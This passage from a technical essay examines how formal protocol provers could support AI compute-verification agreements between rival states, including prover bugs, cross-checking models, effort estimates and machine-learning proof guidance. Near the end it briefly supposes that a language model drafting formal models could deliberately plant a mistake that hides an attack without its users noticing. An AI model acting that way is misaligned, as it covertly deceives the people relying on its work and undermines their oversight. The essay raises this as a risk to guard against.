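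Like the example model, the calculation assumes that the declaring state commits to its records before it learns which segments will be drawn. Nguyen and colleagues choose segments using a value that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger. If the inspectors instead announced a fixed number of draws and revealed them in stages, the declaring state would know after the last draw that nobody would check the remaining segments.

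Inspectors don't have to check all segments equally often. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which concerns privacy-preserving training, gives the chance of detection when segment *t* has its own probability *p_t* of a check:

```
Pr[caught]  =  1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ··· (1 − p_m)      for m illicit segments
```

For example, inspectors who can make about 100 checks might concentrate 80 on the last 2,000 segments. They would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of 50 illicit segments there, but a 12% chance if the 50 were elsewhere. A declaring state that knows the schedule will put illicit work in the segments with fewer checks, so concentrating checks helps only if illicit work is much more valuable at some stages than at others.

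With a tolerance, honest segments can also fail. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing, 100 draws will produce at least one false alarm in about 10% of honest runs. The two states would need to agree in advance on a follow-up step, such as a second re-run, before treating a failed segment as a violation.

Tamarin and ProVerif can't express any of these probabilities. If a model includes the random draw, a lemma that inspectors catch every violation is simply false, because there is always a trace in which they are unlucky. CryptoVerif's fixed set of steps is designed for cryptography, so an analyst would probably have to add the sampling term by hand. EasyCrypt is the best fit of the four, because its users can define the random draw and reason about its probability directly. For a run in which a fraction *s* of the segments is illicit and inspectors draw *k*, they could aim for a bound like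 this:

```
Pr[violation goes unnoticed]
    ≤  (1 − s)^k  +  Adv(forging a signature)  +  Adv(finding a collision)
```

PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can also calculate such probabilities for systems with a limited number of states, though it doesn't provide cryptographic reductions. The difficulty of expressing the probability therefore comes from how these tools are used in practice and which one is chosen. But governments have to choose *s* themselves, by deciding how small a violation they are willing to miss.

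### Distance and time

The inspecting state may want to confirm that a chip is still in the building where it was registered. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that hardware attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is. A distance-bounding protocol can help, by having the inspector's device send a challenge and time the reply. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives after one microsecond came from at most 150 metres away.

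Tamarin models the order of events but not the time between them. In 2018, Sjouke Mauw and colleagues showed that order is enough to check a large class of distance-bounding protocols. They replaced the claim about distance with a claim that the device acts between the challenge going out and the reply coming back. A device that is too far away can't act in that interval, so whoever replies in time must have done so without its help. They checked this claim in Tamarin for many protocols and found previously unreported attacks on two of them.

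The simplification leaves out the actual distances, which engineers have to work out from the time limit and the speed of the device. It also leaves out lucky guesses. Many of these protocols exchange single bits over dozens of rapid rounds, and an attacker can guess each bit correctly at least half the time. The Tamarin models treat all the rounds as one exchange of values that nobody can guess. A separate probability calculation can account for lucky guesses, so this is a practical limit.

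The method is much less precise over long distances. A delay of one millisecond corresponds to up to 150 kilometres, so inspectors would need a timing device close to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart warned that an attacker who has extracted the chip's key can also fake its location. Here, the attacker could do so by answering from a nearby machine while the chip is elsewhere.

### Human error

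Inspectors may forget to compare two serial numbers, or read a secret code to someone who claims to be a colleague. In 2016, David Basin, Saša Radomirović and Lara Schmid showed how to include such mistakes in Tamarin. They describe a person with rewriting rules, like any other party, but let the person depart from the protocol. In the most pessimistic version, the person knows nothing about the protocol and will tell anybody anything. The analyst then adds simple instructions, such as never revealing a certain code, and checks whether the claims hold if the person follows only those instructions.

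This could help whoever writes an inspection manual decide which steps staff must never skip. But a mistake in such a model is either possible or impossible, so the prover can't distinguish an error that happens once a year from one that happens every day. It also can't show whether tired inspectors will follow the manual. Rehearsals could provide some evidence about that, and a second inspector for critical steps would reduce dependence on any one person. An analyst can represent a bribed inspector with a compromise rule, but no such model can show whether somebody will accept a bribe.

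### From the model to the code

The best-known case of a proof that left out a crucial detail involves WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks for many years. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that its handshake was secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the handshake with key reinstallation attacks.

In the handshake, a phone and a Wi-Fi access point agree on a key in four messages, and the phone installs the key after the third. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. Many phones then reinstalled the same key, which reset the counter that supplies a new nonce for each packet. These phones went on to encrypt new packets with nonces they had already used, which can expose the packets' contents. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message. Software makers fixed the flaw by preventing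 devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

The attack didn't contradict the 2005 proof. The key remained secret, as the proof claimed, but the model left out when a device installs the key and what happens to the counter. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a Tamarin model that includes repeated messages, key installation and nonces. The model is detailed enough to show the attacks, and they used it to prove that the repaired protocol prevents them. Cremers and colleagues later listed this model among the two largest automated protocol proofs. Its counters also grow without limit, which makes Tamarin's search harder. The tools can therefore model such details, but including them takes a lot of work.

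Software can also depart from a correct model through ordinary programming errors. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* mentions Heartbleed, which was caused by a missing length check, and a messaging library that omitted steps of its protocol. Even code unrelated to the protocol can break a security property proved for the model, for instance by writing a key to a log file.

The paper presents a method called Diodon that links a Tamarin model to a large program:

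1. The researchers divide the program into a small core, which carries out the protocol, and the rest.
2. They use a program verifier to prove that the core sends and receives only what the Tamarin model allows. This requires detailed annotations in the code.
3. Automatic analysis of the whole program checks that the rest never sends out data that depends on the protocol's secrets, and that it calls the core correctly.

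This method has been applied to a widely used Amazon program with more than 100,000 lines of Go code. Only about 1% of the code had to be verified in detail, which took less than three person-months. The verification showed that the session keys stay secret and that both sides agree on them. The result still assumes that the program has no undefined behaviour and no data races, in which two parts of it access the same memory at once in an uncontrolled way. The method also requires code that keeps the protocol clearly separate from everything else, which designers of a new verification system could plan for from the beginning.

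*AutoTam* goes in the other direction. Developers write the protocol in a special language, and the software both runs it and translates it into a Tamarin model. *AutoTam* proves that the translation is sound if the cryptography is perfect. Its version of the VPN protocol WireGuard works with existing WireGuard software at an acceptable speed. *AutoTam* also checks its two case studies for memory errors, using a tool that systematically explores how the program reacts to arbitrary network input. This check ruled out most types of memory error, but it relied on simplified cryptographic operations.

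Both methods transfer claims that something bad never happens. A program that does nothing would satisfy every such claim, so the methods don't transfer a test like `can_run`, and the developers still have to test that an honest inspection can finish. In AI verification, somebody also has to confirm that the verified program is the one running, which again relies on attestation and intact hardware.

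### A list for inspectors and hardware testers

Supporters of formal models can reply that many of these gaps become useful once modelers state them as assumptions. The states can then give each assumption to the people best able to test it, instead of asking whether a verification design is secure in general.

| Assumption in the model | Kind of limit | Who could test it, and how |
|---|---|---|
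| Only listed chips can train | Principle | Intelligence agencies and inspectors search for other sites |
| The agreed rule serves its purpose | Principle | Policy and AI experts look for permitted ways to build a forbidden system |
| Chip keys never leave the chips | Principle | Hardware laboratories attack sample chips; inspectors examine seals |
| Honest re-runs match | Practice | Engineers from both states repeat known segments on different machines |
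| Inspectors draw enough segments | Practice | Statisticians calculate the chance of missing an agreed violation |
| A timely reply comes from nearby | Practice | Engineers measure the fastest reply at known distances |
| Staff follow the critical steps | Principle | Trainers run rehearsals with deliberate deceptions |
| The software follows the model | Practice | Program verifiers check the core; testers look for what their tools leave out |

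This reply is convincing for assumptions that somebody has written down, but Barbosa and colleagues warn that most security proofs also rest on implicit ones. A list based on the 2005 model of WPA2 wouldn't have led a tester to check whether phones install the same key twice, because the model left out key installation. ProVerif found Signal's empty-key flaw partly because the Signal model closely followed the published code. Hardware testers and inspectors should therefore read the model's rules as well as its list of assumptions, since they are more likely than the modelers to notice that a step from their daily work is missing.

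## Why would a rival state believe the result, and how long would it take?

Suppose the declaring state sends the inspecting state a Tamarin model of the verification design and reports that every lemma holds. The inspecting state can run Tamarin on the same file and get the same answer, but it still has reasons to doubt the result. Tamarin may have a bug. The model may differ from the design the two states are about to sign, or its lemmas may be weaker than they look. The chips may not behave as their manufacturer's documents describe. Rivalry makes these problems worse. For example, a state that knew of a bug in the prover could search for a design that triggers it, whereas ordinary users run into such bugs by accident.

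### Bugs in the provers

OCaml's *proverif*, a software catalogue entry, repeats the guarantee that ProVerif's proofs are sound, but that guarantee applies to the method, and the program can implement the method incorrectly. *New release*, Bruno Blanchet's announcement of ProVerif 2.04, lists a fix to the step that discards redundant clauses, because one of its simplifications "was not correct". Such an error could in principle make ProVerif discard a clause that leads to an attack. The announcement doesn't mention whether any published proof was affected. In the same OCaml catalogue, CryptoVerif's developers warn that their software is still under development and is used at one's own risk.

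*Subterm restriction causes unexpected lemma contradictions* (Witkiewicz, 2026), posted to Tamarin's mailing list in January by a user of the tool, describes a clearer case. The model has two rules. The first rule creates a fresh value *a* and computes *g*(*a*). The second rule takes one value of each kind, and a restriction allows only pairs in which the first value is contained in the second. Tamarin reported that the second rule could never run. It then reported that the second rule could run when a single earlier step had produced both values. The later result implies that the rule can run, so one of the two results had to be wrong.

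Felix Linker replied the next day that this was certainly a bug and he had reproduced it in a smaller model. Tamarin had merged two events into one and then wrongly derived that the event happened before itself. Here the bug only hid a harmless run, but in a security proof the same mistake could make Tamarin discard the case that contains the attack. The model used the containment relation that Cremers, Jacomme and Lukert added for data that grows, such as logs, so a model of the example design might well use it too. Linker suspected that the cause was in how Tamarin orders events, in which case the bug would affect other models too.

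Symbolic Software (2026), which makes a related prover called Verifpal, audited its own engine starting from seven known problem cases. Three were missed attacks, three were false reports, and one was a correct but misleading verdict. It checked two of the corrected results with other provers, and in one of those checks Tamarin proved a property that Verifpal had wrongly rejected.

Public reports like these are a reason to trust the tools more, because a sceptical state can read them and look for further errors itself. Helmholtz's *Tamarin Prover* lists 78 contributors and ten releases between 2012 and 2026. An agreement that relies on a proof should therefore name the version that produced it, and both states should rerun the proof whenever the developers fix an error that could hide an attack. Rerunning it takes little effort once the model and its lemmas exist.

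### Proofs that a small program can check

A state that doesn't trust a large prover can have it write out its proof, then check each step with a much smaller program. General-purpose proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean work this way. A small core checks every step, so mistakes elsewhere in the software can't make the core accept a false theorem.

None of the four main provers currently offers this, though SSProve, which works inside Rocq, does. CryptoVerif prints its proof as a sequence of games that a cryptographer can read. Tamarin can save a proof and check it again later, but it uses the same constraint-solving code for both, so a bug like the one above would go unnoticed.

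The idea has already been applied to symbolic proofs. In 2010, Simon Meier, Cas Cremers and David Basin presented scyther-proof, a forerunner of Tamarin that writes proofs for Isabelle to check. Later work extended automatic proofs in Isabelle to protocols with changing long-term state, which a log needs. These tools handle a narrower range of protocols than Tamarin.

A state could also have its own programmers write a checker for Tamarin's proofs. The checker would confirm that each step follows one of Tamarin's published rules, that each case split covers every case, and that every branch ends in a contradiction. It wouldn't need to search for a proof, but it would need to solve equations between messages, which Tamarin leaves to a separate program called Maude, so it wouldn't be tiny. Still, two rival states could each write one without seeing the other's code.

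### One model, two provers

Until such a checker exists, the most practical safeguard is to run the same model through two provers that work differently. The translation to ProVerif by Morio and colleagues makes this possible for existing Tamarin models. It turns each Tamarin rule into a small ProVerif process that can run any number of times. Facts become rows in tables, so the process looks up the facts on the left of the rule and inserts those on the right. Action facts become events, and lemmas become queries.

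ProVerif can't delete rows from a table, so a plain translation would let a process use the same linear fact twice, and the `Slot` fact in the repaired design would no longer protect `once`. The actual translation adds identifiers to the rows to recover which facts have been used.

Morio and colleagues prove that if ProVerif verifies a translated claim, the claim also holds in the original Tamarin model. Their proof covers a large part of Tamarin's language, but models with multisets or bilinear pairings can't be translated. Support for Diffie–Hellman is partial, and the translation of exclusive-or is approximate and not covered by the proof. A model of the secure channel would need Diffie–Hellman, so that part of the example design might not translate fully.

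Most of the example design's lemmas should fit the translation to ProVerif. Injective agreement, as Tamarin users usually write it, is too complex for the translated queries, so Morio and colleagues split it into the claims that every acceptance has a matching earlier run and that two acceptances of the same data are the same event. The lemmas `origin` and `once` already have these forms. `can_run` would need a change because it requires a trace in which nothing is lost, and ProVerif's queries don't allow this kind of negation. An analyst could remove the compromise rules for that test and drop the condition.

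Morio and colleagues tried the translation on 121 Tamarin models with 566 lemmas. ProVerif accepted 523 of the translated tasks. Among the cases without exclusive-or, both provers reached a definite answer in 238 and agreed in 237. In the remaining case, the translation had already flagged the model as incomplete.

The 237 agreements are good evidence that the two provers rarely disagree on models written by honest researchers. Even if these models were a random sample, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 1.3%. A rival would choose its model deliberately, but it would now have to find a design that misleads both provers in the same way, even though they search by different methods. It could also look for a bug in the translation software, which would also have to be trusted.

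### Why each state should write its own model

Running a second prover on the same model won't reveal that the model is wrong, because both provers will return the same result. The natural remedy is for each state to write its own model from the text of the agreement and then compare results.

Suppose the inspecting state's team models the log as two servers, each of which looks up a slot and then marks it as used. The declaring state's team models the lookup and the marking as a single step. The first team finds an attack on `once`, in which both servers find the same slot free, while the second team gets a proof. To find where the models differ, the teams can follow the attack trace in the second model. It stops when the second server looks up the slot, which is where the teams read the design differently. They then have to ask whether the agreement requires the database to look up and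 mark the slot in one step. If the text doesn't specify this, the fault is in the agreement, and either team might have missed it working alone.

The two 5G teams did something like this by accident, and each found a flaw that the other's model couldn't show. Disagreement is therefore useful even when both teams are competent and honest.

Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Protocol modellers may be even more alike, because there are few of them and many have trained or worked together at a handful of institutions.

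Users also have no standard way to check a model against the real protocol. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 experienced users of Tamarin, ProVerif and related tools, who named this as one of their most persistent difficulties. When a proof failed without producing an attack, they commonly simplified the model, added helper lemmas or reconsidered what to leave out. This is reasonable in research, but after months of such changes the model may no longer match the design closely, and its readers see only the final version. A rival should therefore ask for a list of every simplification and the reason for it.

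The lemmas are easier to share. Each state can write the ones that protect it, since it wants them to be strong. The inspecting state would write `origin`, for example, and the declaring state would write `secrecy`. Both models should then be checked against the combined list. Lemmas are also short enough for officials to go through with an expert. Cheval and colleagues state one of the hardest claims about the Double Ratchet in about 20 lines, although their model is large.

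### Secret chips and firmware

Both teams need a specification to work from, and manufacturers keep much of what their chips do secret. Cloud services show how common this is. In May 2025, Sardar compared the confidential computing offered by three companies:

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can read and rebuild the virtual machine's firmware | Yes | No | No |
| The virtual security chip runs inside the protected machine | No | Yes | No |
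| Customers can fetch the raw attestation evidence directly | Yes | No | Yes |

No company met all three conditions. Where outsiders can't read and rebuild the firmware, the customer has to trust the cloud company for that part of the start-up process.

A modeller can handle a secret component by adding a compromise rule that gives the attacker full control of it. If the claims still hold, nobody needs to know how the component works. This won't work for the example design, because `origin` fails as soon as the attacker has the chip's key, and the secret firmware may be what protects that key.

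The states could agree to use only firmware whose source code both can read. Each would compile the code, compute its hash and compare it with the hash in the chip's evidence. They can't compile circuits, so each might let a small group of the other's experts read the circuit documents in a guarded room. Manufacturers would resist both kinds of disclosure, and a chip-making state may fear that its rival will use what it learns to find attacks. The inspecting state might instead trust chips made by its own companies, but the declaring state would then have to rely on its rival's hardware without seeing the design.

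### Institutions that already ask for proofs

Switzerland has the strictest rules. Since 2014, an ordinance of its Federal Chancellery, which authorises electronic voting, has required both a symbolic and a cryptographic proof for fully verifiable systems. The ordinance also treats parts of the voting system as possibly dishonest, much as the inspecting state treats the declaring state's machines.

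In 2019, Swiss Post published the source code of a voting system built by Scytl. The system had proofs of both kinds, but Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague soon found serious flaws in it. A server shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can link them to voters, and it has to prove that it hasn't changed any. But it didn't have to show that it had chosen certain parameters at random, so a dishonest server could have chosen them in a way that let it change votes and still produce a valid-looking proof. Deriving the parameters in a way that anyone can repeat fixes this. A second flaw was in the proof of correct decryption, where a hash left out part of the statement it was supposed to cover.

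The proofs about the protocol hadn't revealed either flaw because they assumed these components were secure. Swiss Post abandoned that system and developed another. In 2021, Véronique Cortier, Alexandre Debant and Pierrick Gaudry reported an attack on vote secrecy in the replacement, two years before voters first used it. In both cases, outsiders found the problems because Swiss Post had published enough for them to examine the system.

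The Internet Engineering Task Force has less power to insist. In November 2024, supporters of TLS-a, the draft for attestation during the handshake, asked the TLS group to adopt it. The group's Formal Analysis Triage Team then reviewed the draft, and a later ProVerif analysis exposed the flaw in its server authentication. In November 2025, Sardar (2025) showed the newer attestation group a table of eleven security goals, of which TLS-a met five.

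The charter of the IETF's attestation group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, also mentions formal analysis. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, calls it the first IETF charter to do so. But the commitment is fairly weak. The group "will engage with the research community" on formal analysis while it writes the specification, and nothing in the charter requires a finished proof before the group publishes a standard. The charter also forbids changes to TLS's messages or to how TLS derives keys, which is more useful for anyone who wants to keep existing proofs.

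ISO/IEC 29128, an international standard first published in 2011, lists what developers should give an evaluator: a specification of the protocol, a description of the attacker, the security properties, and evidence that the protocol has them. Its first edition ranked the evidence, from informal arguments at the bottom to tool-checked proofs covering any number of protocol runs at the top. The standard is voluntary, but rival states could cite it in an agreement because neither controls it.

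The Swiss case most resembles AI verification in its attackers, since the people who run the system may be the ones who cheat. However, the Chancellery can withhold its authorisation, and no authority has that power over two rival states. The internet engineers also lack such an authority, and they work for competing companies. But a company can ignore a standard it dislikes, and the group can publish a corrected version later, whereas a state that has opened its data centres to inspectors can't take back what they have seen.

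### How much work it takes

The best evidence on time comes from teams that recorded their effort.

| Analysis | Work by people | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3, draft 21 (Tamarin) | About three months of modelling | About a week to prove everything |
| 5G-AKA, 2018 (Tamarin) | Several person-months to guide the search | About five hours |
| SPDM, all modes (Tamarin) | Six to seven person-months, then three to four more | Under three hours for the main claims |
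| Double Ratchet (ProVerif) | Several person-months | 40 minutes for the hardest claim |

In each case, people worked for months to produce final proofs that run in hours or days. For the Double Ratchet, much of that work was finding the right helper lemmas: seven general ones, two for forward secrecy and seven for recovery. Connecting the ratchet to the PQXDH handshake raised the hardest proof's running time from 40 minutes to seven hours and its memory use from 2.7 GB to 46 GB, even in a restricted model.

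A very rough estimate for the example design is 16 to 20 person-months for each state. A model of the chip's evidence might take nine to eleven person-months, as SPDM did. The secure channel might take three, as TLS did, and the log, re-running and verdict perhaps another four to six. The real figure could be higher, because proofs get harder faster than models grow, or lower, because the teams could start from published models. The estimate excludes the computational proofs, the comparison of the two models and any work on chip firmware.

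Hiring more people would help only up to a point. Islam and colleagues describe the community that does this work as small and specialised. They sent about 100 survey invitations to people who had probably used these tools, and found that programming experience transfers only in part. It helps with breaking a problem into cases, but new modellers still have to learn how provers reason. Participants complained of vague error messages and proofs that run on without showing progress, and ProVerif users reported particular trouble with changing state. With only 16 self-selected respondents, the survey can't show how common each problem is, but the complaints match what the teams in the table described.

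Agreeing on what to do about a flaw can take longer than finding it. Sardar presented the failure of TLS-a within six months of the request for adoption. Its supporters withdrew TLS-a more than a year later, and engineers were still arguing about its successor in September 2026. Rival states would argue about findings that favour one side over the other, so they should probably allow more time for negotiation than for proofs. Later revisions would go faster, because a team that already has a model and helper lemmas can often check a small change in days.

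### What machine learning can take over

People guided the proofs behind the figures above by hand, and machine learning has begun to do some of this work. In *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to guide Tamarin's search. At each point, the network estimates which step is most promising and how far the search is from a complete proof. A tree search uses these estimates to choose the next step, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The network then learns from every part of the proof that the search completes.

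Each step in Tamarin takes a lot of computation, so Cosler and colleagues' system can't attempt millions of proofs the way AlphaZero played millions of games. There are also few existing protocol proofs to learn from, so the system learns mostly from its own attempts at the protocol in question. By contrast, AlphaProof, a similar system for mathematics in Lean, trained on 80 million machine-translated statements.

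On 16 case studies, it found more proofs automatically than Tamarin's standard search did. Its proofs were also shorter than those Tamarin found with expert-written heuristics. This could save some of the months teams spend guiding the prover, but they would still have to write the model and decide what to state in the lemmas.

A sceptical state can use such a system without trusting it, because the network only proposes steps, and Tamarin carries them out and checks the finished proof. If the network is badly trained, or a rival has tampered with it, the worst it can do is fail to find a proof, unless its steps trigger a bug in Tamarin. The same holds for Lean and EasyCrypt, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. The reader can ignore the author's motives after confirming that the theorem is the one the states agreed on and that the proof has no extra assumptions or unproved steps. Lean can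 list the assumptions behind a theorem automatically.

Nothing comparable exists for a model. A proof is right if it follows from a fixed statement by fixed rules, and a program can check that. A model is right if it matches a text written in ordinary language and machines that exist in the world, so a person has to compare them. In 2024, Abdullah Al Ishtiaq and colleagues presented Hermes, a system that reads 4G and 5G specifications and drafts formal models from them. They reported an accuracy of 81% to 87%. More recent language models may well do better, but small error rates add up. If a system got each rule right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a model with 71 rules, like the one for SPDM, would still contain at least one mistake about half the time:

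```
1 − 0.99^71  ≈  51%
```

One mistake can be enough, as the word `any` in the first version of `Accept` shows. A dishonest author could also make such a mistake deliberately to hide an attack, and a language model trained by one of the states could do this without its users noticing.

Models drafted by language models are still useful for finding attacks. Hermes's models led to the discovery of three new vulnerabilities and 19 known attacks. Engineers can test an attack from a doubtful model by following its trace in the specification or on real equipment, but a proof from the same model has no trace to follow. Each state could therefore let language models draft models freely and take the resulting attacks seriously, while keeping its own people responsible for the model behind the final proof.

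Generating the model from a program, as *AutoTam* does, avoids some of this problem. *AutoTam* handles protocols with loops, which most earlier translators restricted or left to people, and supplies templates for common secrecy and authentication claims. Because the protocol description also runs, engineers can connect it to independently written software. If the description has a message format wrong, the two will usually fail to communicate, so engineers can find the mistake before anyone attempts a proof. The test is weaker for checks that only matter under attack, because honest software never triggers them. Someone still has to compare those parts of the description with the text of the agreement.
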